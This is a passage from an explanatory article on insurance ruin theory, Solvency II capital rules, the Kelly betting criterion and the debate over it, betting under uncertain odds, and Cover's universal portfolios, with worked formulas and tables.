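while ruin is certain if $\rho < 1$. *A proof of a conjecture in the Cramér-Lundberg model with investments* (2010) shows that it is also certain at exactly 1.

For an asset with a mean return of 8 percent a year and a volatility of 20 percent, $\rho$ is 4, and doubling a large reserve divides the chance of ruin by about eight. At a volatility of 30 percent, doubling the reserve divides that chance by only 1.7. At 40 percent, $\rho$ is 1 and ruin is certain however large the reserve is.

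The threshold comes from the same gap between average and typical growth as in the percentage coin game. The expected price grows at the rate $a$, but the logarithm of the price grows at $a - \sigma^2/2$ on average, which is positive only if $\rho$ is above 1. With a volatility of 40 percent and expected price growth of 8 percent a year, the typical price does not grow. Investment losses then eventually shrink any reserve to a level at which ordinary claims can exhaust it.

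An insurer can reduce its risk of ruin by investing less in the risky asset. If it keeps a fixed share $k$ of its capital in that asset and the rest in cash without interest, the condition in *In the Life Insurance Business Risky Investments are Dangerous* (2015) implies that $\rho$ becomes $2a/(k\sigma^2)$. With half the reserve in the asset with 40 percent volatility, $\rho$ is 2, so ruin is no longer certain and its probability falls in proportion to $1/u$.

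Investing a fixed amount of money in a risky asset has a different effect from investing a fixed share of the reserve. *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* describes an insurer with light-tailed claims that keeps the same sum in the risky asset however rich it becomes. With the right sum, its chance of ruin falls exponentially as the reserve grows, faster than it would without any investment. The risky investment becomes a smaller fraction of the reserve, so a market crash can no longer take a large part of the insurer's capital, though the insurer still gains something from the asset's average return.

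Antipov and Kabanov (2026), in *On Integral Equations in the Ruin Theory with Risky Investments*, extend the power law to models with infinitely many small claims. They consider the classical theory obsolete because modern insurers may invest their reserves and are sometimes legally required to.

An insurer that chose its investments by the power-law approximation could put too much in the risky asset. Promyslov, Romanov and Yurieva (2026), in *Exact solution of the ruin problem with proportional investments*, found an exact formula for the chance of ruin with exponential claims and compared it with the approximation. At a reserve of 35 average claims, the approximate chance of ruin is lowest with 54 percent in the risky asset, while the true chance is lowest with 24 percent. At a reserve of 60, the figures are 37 and 14 percent.

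The discrepancy arises because the power law becomes accurate only when the reserve is far above a threshold. In the examples, this threshold equals about eight years of premiums for a moderately volatile portfolio and several decades for a cautious one, while an insurer's capital equals only one or two years of premiums. When Promyslov and colleagues varied the model's parameters, the approximate optimum was always between 1.6 and 4 times the exact one. An insurer that optimized the approximate formula would therefore take too much risk, even if it knew every parameter exactly.

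### The 99.5 percent standard

Solvency II, the European Union's capital rules for insurers, uses a version of the ruin probability. *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, published by the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, sets an insurer's capital requirement at its 99.5 percent value-at-risk over one year, which is the loss it has only a 0.5 percent chance of exceeding in that year. An insurer that just meets the requirement should therefore run out of capital in no more than one year in 200.

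The horizon is much shorter than in Lundberg's theory. If each insurer had a 0.5 percent risk of failure every year, independent of earlier years, 39 percent would fail within a century. The rule relies on repeated checks to give supervisors and owners a chance to act between bad years, but they would not have that chance if a single claim used up the whole reserve.

Value-at-risk also leaves out the size of losses beyond the limit. One exponential claim in 200 exceeds 5.3, and the claims above that limit average 6.3. For Pareto claims, the same one-in-200 limit is 13.1, and the claims above it average 27.3.

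The limit also has to be estimated, and Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, objects that insurers typically have only about 15 years of archived data from which to extrapolate to the worst year in 200. If such a year has a 0.5 percent chance of occurring in any given year, 93 percent of 15-year records will contain none. Estimating that probability by counting such years, with a typical error of a tenth of its value, would take about 20,000 years of comparable data.

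Frezal doubts that a fitted curve can replace the missing years, since extreme events may follow different rules from ordinary ones. In his example, once a stock market has fallen by half, panic might drive it down by 80 percent, or the authorities might suspend trading and stop the fall. Data on small fluctuations cannot establish which is more likely. Defenders of the method answer that it is better than nothing, and a common rule at least forces every insurer to hold some capital against bad years. But Frezal makes a good case for treating the one-in-200 figure as a convention, with wide and explicit margins of error.

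Insurers have more data on individual claims than on whole years, and for light-tailed claims that solves much of the problem. After 100 exponential claims, the observed average is typically off by about 10 percent. If an insurer estimates the mean claim at 1 when the true mean is 1.1, its reserve of 26.5 leaves a 12 percent chance of ruin instead of 1 percent. After 10,000 claims, the typical error is 1 percent, and an underestimate of that size raises the chance of ruin only to about 1.3 percent.

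Even with 10,000 claims, an insurer facing heavy-tailed losses can't estimate the tail precisely, because only the largest claims carry much information about it. If the insurer estimates the Pareto exponent from its 100 largest claims and the true exponent is 2, the typical error is about 0.2. With the mean claim and the loading held fixed, the large-reserve approximation gives a reserve of about 210 for a 1 percent chance of ruin if the exponent is 2.2, and about 1,900 if it is 1.8.

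The problem is harder for an insurer whose several lines of business may suffer extreme losses together. *Multivariate Ruin in Lévy-driven Insurance Risk Models under Heavy Tails* (2026) derives approximations for this case and compares them with simulations at loadings of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. To apply them, an insurer would have to estimate how heavy the tail is and which combinations of losses can bankrupt it. The paper leaves to later work the question of how errors in those estimates would change the chance of ruin and the division of capital among the lines.

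## The Kelly criterion and the argument over it

A gambler who bets a fixed share of their wealth each round avoids the barrier at zero but, as in the percentage game, can still see that wealth shrink if the share is too large. In 1956 John Kelly of Bell Labs showed which share makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. The mathematician Edward Thorp learned of the idea from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and used it to size his bets at blackjack, where he had found he could beat the casino by counting cards.

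### Deriving the Kelly fraction

Suppose a gambler wins an even-money bet with probability $p$ and stakes a share $f$ of the current holding each round. A win multiplies the holding by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$, so after $n$ rounds with $S$ wins it is

$$W_n = W_0\,(1+f)^S(1-f)^{n-S}.$$

Logarithms turn the product into a sum. In the long run the proportion of wins, $S/n$, approaches $p$, so the average change per round in the logarithm of wealth approaches

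$$g(f) = p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f).$$

This is the growth rate. At its maximum the derivative is zero:

$$\frac{p}{1+f} = \frac{1-p}{1-f}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad f^* = 2p-1.$$

A gambler who wins 60 percent of the time should therefore stake 20 percent. If $p$ is one half or less, the best stake is zero.

For a bet that pays $b$ dollars per dollar staked, the same steps give

$$f^* = \frac{bp-(1-p)}{b}.$$

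The numerator is the edge, the expected gain per dollar staked, so the stake shrinks as the odds lengthen if the edge stays the same. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, compares bets that all have an edge of 14 percent. The Kelly fraction is 14 percent for an even-money bet that wins 57 percent of the time, but only 2.8 percent for a 5-to-1 bet that wins 19 percent of the time. In one of his lottery examples, unpopular numbers have an edge of 82.7 percent, but a player with 10 million dollars should buy only 65 one-dollar tickets.

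Kelly stakes can also be very large. The investor Mohnish Pabrai once considered a company whose shares he thought had an 80 percent chance of at least doubling, a 19 percent chance of breaking even and a 1 percent chance of becoming worthless. The Kelly fraction was 97.5 percent of his wealth, but he invested 10 percent.

If a losing bet takes only a fraction $a$ of the stake, the formula becomes $f^* = (bp - a(1-p))/(ab)$. For the percentage game, where $b$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 0.4, this gives one quarter, so a player who stakes everything bets four times the Kelly fraction.

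### The cost of overbetting

The table follows a gambler who starts with 100 dollars and wins even-money bets 60 percent of the time.

| Share staked | Growth rate per round | Median holding after 100 rounds | Expected holding after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0150 | 450 dollars | 724 dollars |
| 20% | 0.0201 | 749 dollars | 5,050 dollars |
| 30% | 0.0147 | 437 dollars | about 33,900 dollars |
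| 40% | −0.0024 | 78 dollars | about 220,000 dollars |
| 100% | minus infinity | 0 | about 8.3 billion dollars |

Staking half the Kelly fraction keeps three quarters of the maximum growth. On a bet that wins three times out of five, growth stays positive up to a stake of about 39 percent of the bankroll. At 40 percent the typical gambler loses money, and a gambler who stakes everything each round has a 0.6 percent chance of lasting ten rounds.

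Betting 10 or 30 percent of wealth gives nearly the same growth rate, but betting 30 percent causes much larger swings. For any stake between the Kelly fraction and the stake at which growth falls to zero, some smaller stake gives the same growth rate with less risk, and the larger stake improves only expected wealth.

### What Kelly and Breiman proved

Kelly's result, derived above, is that a gambler's realized growth rate approaches $g(f)$ with probability 1, and that the Kelly fraction maximizes this rate. In 1961 the statistician Leo Breiman proved two stronger properties, which Thorp (2006) restates in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*. The first is that, with probability 1, the ratio of a Kelly bettor's wealth to that of anyone using an essentially different strategy grows without limit. Roughly, a strategy is essentially different if its expected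 log wealth falls further and further behind the Kelly bettor's.

Breiman's second result is that, as a goal becomes more distant, the percentage by which any strategy can improve on Kelly's expected time to reach it shrinks to zero. In the 60 percent game, a Kelly bettor takes about 460 rounds on average to turn 100 dollars into a million, while someone who stakes 10 percent takes about 615.

Both theorems describe limits, and *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* (1993) warns that it can take many plays to approach them when the bets are risky. After 100 rounds of the 60 percent game, the Kelly bettor has about a 70 percent chance of being ahead of the one who stakes 10 percent. After 1,000 rounds the chance is about 94 percent. The lead takes much longer to appear when the edge is smaller. If $p$ is 0.51, Thorp's figures imply that after 10,000 bets a Kelly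 bettor has only a 69 percent chance of being ahead of someone who stakes half as much.

Thorp answers that an advantage can matter even if it takes a long time to show. A gambler making one-unit bets with an edge of 1.1 percent needs two million bets to have an 84 percent chance of beating someone with an edge of 1 percent, yet nobody would choose the worse game because the difference is slow to appear. The comparison is not quite fair, because a higher edge improves the gambler's chances of reaching every level of winnings, while a larger stake makes the bad outcomes worse.

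### The chance of a large loss

A short martingale argument shows how bad those outcomes can be. At the Kelly fraction, a win multiplies wealth by $2p$ and a loss multiplies it by $2(1-p)$. The expected value of $1/W$ after one more round is therefore

$$\frac{1}{W}\left(\frac{p}{2p} + \frac{1-p}{2(1-p)}\right) = \frac{1}{W}.$$

If wealth $W$ is measured in multiples of the starting sum, $1/W$ starts at 1. If wealth ever falls to a fraction $x$ of the starting sum, $1/W$ reaches $1/x$. If it never does, wealth grows without limit and $1/W$ goes to zero. The chance of the fall times $1/x$ must equal 1, so the chance is $x$. A Kelly bettor therefore has a 50 percent chance of losing half the starting sum at some point, and a 10 percent chance of losing nine tenths of it.

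In a game with separate rounds these figures are slightly too high, because wealth usually jumps a little past $x$. They are exact in continuous time, where the gambler makes endless tiny bets. Thorp gives the general formula for a gambler who stakes $c$ times the Kelly fraction:

$$P(\text{wealth ever falls to } x) = x^{\,2/c-1}.$$

| Stake | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever losing half | Chance of ever losing 90% |
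|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter Kelly | 44% | 0.8% | 1 in 10 million |
| Half Kelly | 75% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| Full Kelly | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| One and a half times Kelly | 75% | 79% | 46% |
| Twice Kelly | 0 | certain | certain |

At half Kelly the exponent is 3, so the chance of falling to $x$ is only $x^3$. Thorp reports that most gamblers and investors he knew of strongly preferred half Kelly or something near it, and would give up a quarter of their growth for the extra safety. Betting a smaller stake, which gamblers call fractional Kelly, also leaves room for errors in the estimated edge.

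The growth curve does not determine how far below full Kelly a cautious bettor should bet. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* (2022) proposes dividing the growth rate by its volatility, and by that measure the best stake on the 60 percent coin is zero.

The continuous formulas fail badly when a rare loss can be very large. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) considers an investment that gains 15 percent with probability 0.95 and loses 95 percent otherwise. A common approximation that uses only the mean and variance of the return gives an optimal fraction of 100 percent, but investing everything makes the expected logarithm of wealth fall by about 0.017 a round. The exact Kelly fraction is two thirds, and even then the expected maximum drawdown, the largest percentage fall in wealth from a peak, is about 90 percent. To keep it to 20 percent, an investor can put in only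 about a tenth of their wealth.

### Limiting the drawdown directly

Fractional Kelly scales every bet down by the same factor. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, instead maximize the growth rate under a limit on the chance that wealth ever falls below a share $\alpha$ of its starting value. That problem is hard to solve exactly, so they replace the limit with a stricter condition. If $R$ is the random factor by which one round multiplies wealth, they require

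$$\mathbb{E}\left[R^{-\lambda}\right] \le 1,$$

and prove that the chance of falling below $\alpha$ is then less than $\alpha^\lambda$.

This is Lundberg's bound for the logarithm of wealth. If $u = \ln(1/\alpha)$ is the distance to the floor on the logarithmic scale, then $\alpha^\lambda = e^{-\lambda u}$, and $\lambda$ serves as the adjustment coefficient. The coefficient is 1 for full Kelly and, in continuous time, 3 for half Kelly. An insurer's coefficient follows from its premiums and claims, whereas a bettor can choose the coefficient first and then find a stake that achieves it.

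A bettor who keeps part of their wealth in cash and doesn't borrow also has an advantage over an insurer with heavy-tailed claims, because the bettor's loss per round is bounded on the logarithmic scale. Such an insurer has no adjustment coefficient. Busseti and colleagues show that if at least one bet has a positive edge, some stake satisfies the condition and still gives positive growth, however strict the limit.

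For example, a bettor who accepts at most a 10 percent chance of ever losing 30 percent of their wealth needs $\lambda = 6.46$. The same $\lambda$ keeps the chance of losing half to about 1.1 percent. In the 60 percent game, the stake drops from 20 percent of wealth to about 5.4 percent, and the growth rate falls to a little under half its maximum.

For a single bet with two outcomes, the method always gives a fractional Kelly stake, but it can do better than fractional Kelly when there are many bets to combine. Busseti and colleagues simulated 100 rounds with 19 risky bets, some of which could occasionally lose 80 percent or double. Full Kelly had a growth rate of 0.062, but wealth fell by more than 30 percent in about 40 percent of runs. Their method reduced that risk to about 10 percent with a growth rate of 0.047, compared with about 0.035 for fractional Kelly at the same risk. In a second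 example, with returns that varied more smoothly, the two methods performed about equally well.

### Samuelson's objection

These results identify the stake that will probably leave the gambler with the most money. The economist Paul Samuelson argued that this was not a good enough reason to choose it. Economists describe a person's attitude to risk by a utility function, which gives a value to each level of wealth, and assume that the person picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. Kelly's rule maximizes expected utility for someone with logarithmic utility, which Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738. For such a person, every doubling of wealth is worth the same, and losing everything is infinitely bad.

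In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, a 1971 paper reprinted in 2011, Samuelson argued against the belief that the rule is also nearly optimal for everyone else if the sequence of bets is long enough. In 1979 he wrote *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, almost entirely in words of one syllable. He concedes at the start that the Kelly bettor will beat him "with odds that go to one as N soars", but he still would not follow the rule because it did not suit his taste for risk.

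In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson imagined three investors. Dick has logarithmic utility. Harriet is more cautious, with utility $-1/W$, and Tom is bolder, with utility $\sqrt{W}$. In the 60 percent game, Dick would stake 20 percent, Harriet about 10 percent and Tom about 38 percent. The table shows the guaranteed sum that Harriet and Tom would each find just as good as playing 100 rounds at each stake. All three start with 100 dollars.

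| Stake | Median result | Worth to Harriet | Worth to Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harriet's, 10% | 450 dollars | 276 dollars | 572 dollars |
| Dick's, 20% | 749 dollars | 100 dollars | 1,979 dollars |
| Tom's, 38% | 111 dollars | 3 cents | 5,050 dollars |

Harriet values 100 rounds of Kelly betting at exactly the 100 dollars she started with. By the martingale argument, the expected value of $1/W$ stays constant at the Kelly fraction, so Kelly betting gives her the same expected utility as not playing, after any number of rounds. The value she places on betting her own stake grows by about 1 percent a round, so the gap between the two strategies widens in a longer game. Dick will almost certainly end up richer than Harriet, but her utility function gives great weight to the rare runs in which he loses nearly everything.

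This settles the mathematical question. Being almost sure to end ahead does not imply higher expected utility at any horizon.

### The replies from Thorp and Ziemba

Ziemba accepts this, calling Samuelson's points theoretically correct and saying that the rule's defenders never claimed it was best for every utility function. Thorp himself, with Robert Whitley, had shown in 1972 that different utility functions lead to different choices. Ziemba also gives a simulation that supports Samuelson's warning about bad outcomes. Each of its 1,000 runs starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with a 14 percent edge.

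| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | 17,269 dollars | 8,043 dollars |
| Runs that ended above 100,000 dollars | 166 | 1 |
| Runs that ended with no gain | 130 | 46 |
| Worst run | 18 dollars | 145 dollars |

Ziemba defends the rule as useful to people who make many bets and want their wealth to grow. He draws on Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, who pointed out that, with probability 1, the Kelly investor eventually moves ahead of a given rival with another fixed portfolio and stays ahead forever. Markowitz thought it reasonable to call that doing better in the long run, but agreed that an investor with a finite life need not care. He also noted that the dispute depends on Samuelson's assumption that the utility of final wealth stays fixed as the game gets longer. If an investor instead has a fixed preference about the growth rate achieved,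 Kelly's rule is asymptotically optimal.

Thorp's case is more practical. His investment partnership, which used the criterion, had compounded at about 20 percent a year for 28 years by 1998. Ziemba adds that Warren Buffett, George Soros and John Maynard Keynes invested as if they were Kelly bettors or close to it, though he admits the evidence for Buffett and Soros is circumstantial. Such lists are weak support for the rule because they leave out investors who made equally concentrated bets and lost. Thorp's record also depended on finding good bets, which no staking rule can do.

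Their case against overbetting is stronger. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* (2011), call logarithmic utility the riskiest that anyone should consider, because betting more than Kelly reduces both growth and security. Tom could reply that he is maximizing his own expected utility, and by that standard he is right. But his stake leaves the typical player with 111 dollars after 100 rounds of a very favorable game, and most people who saw that figure would probably decide that they did not share his tastes. The argument does not apply to Harriet, who stakes about half Kelly, the level at which Thorp found that most practitioners felt comfortable.

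### Is Kelly only logarithmic utility?

The dispute resurfaced in 2021 on the web forum LessWrong. SimonM's *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility* argued that the rule is about repeated bets, whose gains and losses compound.

A reply titled *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* objected that repeating a bet does not by itself change how much someone should stake. Someone who values every dollar equally should still stake everything in every favorable round, even though over many rounds they will almost certainly go broke. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt that they value every dollar equally.

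The reply then considers whether a long series of bets might push any cautious person toward Kelly's rule. Its author had expected that it would, but a result by the economist Jan Mossin rules this out. With power utilities such as Harriet's and Tom's, the best stake in each round is the same however many rounds remain, so a longer series does not move Harriet's stake toward Dick's.

The author is also not persuaded by the fact that, over many rounds, the Kelly fraction gives about the highest median wealth of any fixed stake, because someone who cares only about the median ignores how bad the worst 49 percent of outcomes are. The author also considers it arbitrary to maximize growth along a single history. Ole Peters takes that approach in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), where he interprets expected log wealth as a time-average growth rate rather than a utility.

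The author accepts one argument that does not depend on logarithmic utility: a rival can beat a Kelly bettor at most half the time. This matters to anyone who mainly wants to be richer than other people. Thorp's chapter qualifies this claim. In a single round of the 60 percent game, a rival who stakes slightly more than the Kelly fraction finishes ahead whenever the bet wins, which is 60 percent of the time. The claim holds in the long run against a rival who stakes any other fixed share.

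Despite its title, the reply concludes that Kelly is a decent rule of thumb, because people's utility for money seems, from other evidence, to be roughly logarithmic. SimonM answered the theoretical objections by saying that he did not know his own utility function, but did know that he wanted to be able to repeat his bets without risking ruin. For someone in that position, the Kelly fraction makes more sense as an upper limit than as a target, because only someone with a taste for risk like Tom's would stake more, and anyone more cautious than Dick should stake less anyway.

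## Betting while still learning the odds

The Kelly fraction depends on the chance of winning, and outside a casino nobody knows that chance exactly. A learning agent has to estimate it from past results while it continues to choose stakes. If its estimate is too high, it will overbet without noticing.

### The cost of a wrong estimate

Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far an estimate is from the truth. If a coin lands heads with probability $p$ and a bettor believes the probability is $q$, it is

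$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise.

On an even-money bet on heads, a Kelly bettor who believes $q$ stakes $2q-1$. A win multiplies wealth by $2q$ and a loss by $2(1-q)$, so the growth rate is

$$g = p\ln(2q) + (1-p)\ln\big(2(1-q)\big) = \mathrm{KL}(p,\tfrac12) - \mathrm{KL}(p,q).$$

The first term is the most growth the coin allows, and the second is the growth lost to the error. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI models on football betting, gives the same identity for any fair odds, with the probabilities implied by the odds in place of 1/2. A bettor makes money only if their estimate is closer to the truth than the odds are. Real bettors must also overcome the bookmaker's margin, about 5.3 percent in that test.

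The table shows the results of different beliefs when the true chance of heads is 0.55 and the bettor starts with 100 dollars and can bet only on heads.

| Believed chance of heads | Stake | Growth rate per round | Median holding after 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | none | 0 | 100 dollars |
| 0.525 | 5% | 0.0038 | 212 dollars |
| 0.55 | 10% | 0.0050 | 272 dollars |
| 0.575 | 15% | 0.0037 | 211 dollars |
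| 0.60 | 20% | −0.0001 | 97 dollars |
| 0.65 | 30% | −0.0162 | 4 dollars |

Small errors in the estimated odds reduce growth by about the same amount in either direction, but large overestimates do more harm than large underestimates. A pessimist who puts the chance of heads at 0.45 stays out and only misses growth of 0.005 a round, while the bankroll of an optimist who puts it at 0.65 shrinks by 0.016 a round. The pessimist does better because they can decline to bet. If they could also bet on tails, they would stake 10 percent on it and their bankroll would shrink by about 0.015 a round, nearly as much as the optimist's.

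Errors about the size of wins and losses can do similar damage. Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, simulate a stock that either rises by half or falls by a third each period, with equal probability, and a bond that pays 5 percent. A Kelly investor with correct estimates puts 20 percent in the stock. One who thinks the price will either triple or fall by two thirds puts in 46 percent, and their wealth then grows more slowly than if they held only the bond. Lillo and colleagues prove that an option on the stock adds nothing when the estimates are right, but that a suitable mix of a portfolio with the option and one without it is robust to this error in the long run. Their model prices the option from the same mistaken estimates, so the protection might be worth less in a market that priced the option more accurately.

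### Shrinking the stake

Suppose a bettor estimates the 0.55 coin's chance of winning as 0.45 half the time and 0.65 the other half. The estimates are right on average, but the bettor's wealth shrinks by about 0.8% a round, because the bettor stakes nothing on the low estimate and too much on the high one. If the bettor halves every stake, wealth grows by about 0.2% a round.

Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, ask how far a bettor should go in this direction. As Morse, in *Fractional Kelly*, explains, they hold the true probability fixed, average the growth rate over the estimates the bettor might have made, and look for the share $k$ of the Kelly stake that makes this average highest. For an even-money bet, the answer is roughly

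$$k = \frac{e^2}{e^2+\sigma^2},$$

where $e$ is the distance of $p$ from one half and $\sigma$ is the typical error of the estimate. If $p$ is 0.7, a typical error of 0.05 calls for 94 percent of the Kelly stake and an error of 0.2 for half of it. Baker and McHale found that shrunken stakes beat raw Kelly stakes both in simulations and on tennis betting data. The formula assumes that the bettor can take either side, so that estimates that are too low also cause losses.

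The bettor does not know $e$, so they have to use an estimate. With a true chance of 0.55 and a typical error of 0.1, the formula gives a $k$ of 20 percent. A bettor who estimates the chance at 0.65 gets a $k$ of 69 percent, which lowers their stake from 30 percent of their wealth to 21. That is still about twice the stake of someone who knows the true chance.

Thorp also advises bettors to stake less than their estimates imply. He compares growth rates when the true edge is half the estimate, equal to it, or one and a half times as large. The table gives these rates, scaled so that full Kelly has a rate of 1 when the estimate is right.

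| Stake, relative to the estimated Kelly stake | True edge half as large | Estimate correct | True edge 1.5 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Full | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| One and a half | −0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

If the three cases are equally likely, full Kelly has the best average, 1 compared with 0.75 for either alternative. Uncertainty in both directions therefore does not by itself justify a smaller stake. Thorp's argument for one also depends on his claim that estimates are usually too high. Investors find strategies by searching through old data, where some will look good by chance, and a strategy that does work attracts competitors who reduce its profits. Even at blackjack, where a player can calculate the odds, tired players make mistakes. Thorp suggests staking between half and all of the estimated Kelly fraction.

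### The Bayesian bettor

The two calculations disagree because Baker and McHale average over possible estimates with the true value of $p$ fixed, while the averages from Thorp's table are over possible true values with the estimate fixed. The second approach is Bayesian. A Bayesian bettor starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of $p$, called the prior, and updates it after every round to get the posterior. *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion* (Browne and Whitt, 1996) derives the best policies for a bettor with logarithmic utility who learns in this way.

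On a single even-money bet, a bettor who is unsure of the win probability $p$ should stake the usual Kelly fraction with the posterior mean $\bar p$ in place of $p$, or $2\bar p - 1$. The growth rate at a stake of $f$, $p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$, is linear in $p$, so averaging it over the posterior just replaces $p$ with $\bar p$. Uncertainty about $p$ therefore doesn't by itself lower the best stake on such a bet, though many people believe it always does.

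Later rounds do not change this, because each round's change in log wealth adds to the total, and the bettor learns the same amount from each toss whatever the stake.

One bettor is certain that $p$ is 0.6, and another thinks it equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. Both stake 20 percent on the first toss. After heads, the second bettor's mean estimate of $p$ rises to 0.75 and the stake rises to 50 percent. After tails, the estimate falls to 0.375 and the second bettor should stop betting on heads. The unsure bettor has the better prospects, since a coin with $p = 0.9$ allows a growth rate of 0.37 a round and one with $p = 0.6$ allows only 0.02.

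Doubt can still affect the stake through the prior. After seven heads and three tails, a bettor who first thought every value of $p$ equally likely has a posterior mean of 2/3 and stakes a third of their wealth. A bettor whose prior was equivalent to having already seen 50 heads and 50 tails has a posterior mean of 0.518 and stakes less than 4 percent.

*Never Go Full Kelly*, a LessWrong post, recommends the shrinkage formula. In the comments, Abram objected that a log bettor's probability already includes any doubt about the model, so shrinking the stake as well makes no sense. The original poster replied that overestimates cost more than underestimates. Abram thought this judged the bettor as if the true frequency were known.

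Abram is right about a bettor whose estimate really is a posterior mean, but raw estimates often are not. Someone who knew that their method returned 0.45 or 0.65 for a coin whose true chance was 0.55 would read both results as 0.55, and could then stake the full 10 percent. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) states the general rule. If $s^2$ is the average squared edge and $\tau^2$ the average squared error in estimating it, both in suitable units, the best share of the raw Kelly stake is

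$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}.$$

Bayes' rule shrinks the estimate by this same factor. When edges and errors are equally large, half Kelly on the raw estimate is the same bet as full Kelly on the corrected one, and full Kelly on the raw estimate produces no growth. A bettor who shrinks the estimate and then also cuts the stake for the same error corrects for it twice, which is safe but gives up growth. *Optimal Betting* (Hakobyan and Lototsky, 2025) reports that Rising and Wyner found a similar equivalence for investors who shrink their estimated returns toward the risk-free rate.

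A bettor can also move their probability estimate toward the one implied by the market's odds. Before the 2020 US presidential election, betting markets gave Joe Biden about a 60 percent chance of winning, and the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave him about 90 percent. A Kelly bettor who believed FiveThirtyEight would have staked 75 percent of their wealth. One who gave the two forecasts equal weight would have put the probability at 75 percent and staked 37.5 percent of their wealth, half as much. Bill Benter, who bet on Hong Kong horse races with a computer model, combined its probabilities with those implied by the public's bets. Grady and colleagues report that he also used fractional Kelly to reduce his sensitivity to the remaining errors.

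Uncertainty does lower the best stake when several simultaneous bets depend on the same unknown. Suppose the bettor must bet on two tosses of the coin before seeing either result. If $p$ is known to be 0.6, the best stake is about 19 percent of wealth on each toss. If $p$ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, it is about 14 percent, because a bad coin would probably lose both bets.

### Universal portfolios

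A Bayesian needs a prior, and a poor one can lead to large losses. Thomas Cover's *Universal Portfolios* (1991) presents an investment method with a guarantee that holds for every sequence of results, without any assumption about how the market behaves.

In the coin game, the bettor divides the money equally among imaginary managers, one for each value of $q$ between 0 and 1. Each manager bets as if $q$ were the true chance of heads and never changes their mind. After $n$ rounds with $h$ heads, manager $q$ has multiplied their money by $2^n q^h(1-q)^{n-h}$. The best manager in hindsight is the one with $q = h/n$. The average over all managers, which is what the bettor holds, is

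$$\frac{2^n}{(n+1)\binom{n}{h}}.$$

Dividing the best manager's result by this average gives

$$(n+1)\binom{n}{h}\left(\frac{h}{n}\right)^{h}\left(1-\frac{h}{n}\right)^{n-h}.$$

The factor after $n+1$ is the probability of $h$ heads in $n$ tosses of a coin with $p = h/n$, so it cannot exceed 1. The bettor therefore ends with at least $1/(n+1)$ of the best manager's wealth, and the regret in log wealth is at most $\ln(n+1)$.

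The managers' combined stake is always $2(h+1)/(n+2) - 1$, so the bettor doesn't need to track them separately. A Bayesian who started with every value of $p$ equally likely would bet the same amount.

The table assumes that exactly 55 percent of tosses are heads and that the bettor starts with 100 dollars.

| Rounds | Log growth of the best fixed stake | Regret | Bettor's holding |
|---|---|---|---|
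| 100 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 20 dollars |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 590 dollars |
| 10,000 | 50 | 4.4 | about $7 \times 10^{21}$ dollars |

Growth is proportional to the number of rounds and regret rises only with the logarithm of that number, so the growth lost to learning eventually becomes negligible by comparison. But this bettor loses four fifths of the money in the first hundred rounds. After $n$ tosses, the squared error of the observed frequency averages about $p(1-p)/n$, which reduces expected growth by about $1/(2n)$ per round, whatever $p$ is. At $n = 100$ the reduction is 0.005, as much as the coin's whole growth rate. With a coin at 0.51, a bettor who trusts the observed frequency needs about 2,500 tosses before the reduction falls to the coin's growth rate.

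A bettor who keeps half the starting money in cash and gives the other half to Cover's managers can never lose more than half. *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* (Agrawal and Ramdas, 2026) shows that splitting the starting money between two strategies gives a regret no more than a constant above that of the better one. For this even split, the constant is $\ln 2$. In the example, the bettor has 60 dollars after 100 rounds and about 345 after 1,000.

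Agrawal and Ramdas also prove that the regret from Cover's method stays below $\ln(n+1) + 1$ when results can fall anywhere between two fixed limits. When they give more of the money to managers who make very small bets, regret still grows at most logarithmically on every sequence, and it falls to roughly $\ln\ln n$ in typical games where the bettor has no edge.

Cover's result was for stocks, where the managers hold different fixed mixes and rebalance them every day. With two stocks, the investor typically finishes within a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ of the best mix after $n$ days, and each further stock widens the gap by another factor of that size. The order of good and bad days doesn't affect the final wealth, so Cover notes that a crash like that of 1929 does no more harm than the same bad days scattered among good ones. *Universal Portfolios with Side Information*, by Cover and Ordentlich,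 extends the guarantee to investors who vary the mix in response to outside signals.

Learning is this cheap only under two conditions. The first is that stakes are divisible, so the bettor can risk very little while the odds are unclear and keep betting after a bad start. A casino with a 25-dollar minimum bet would turn away the bettor who has 20 dollars left after 100 rounds.

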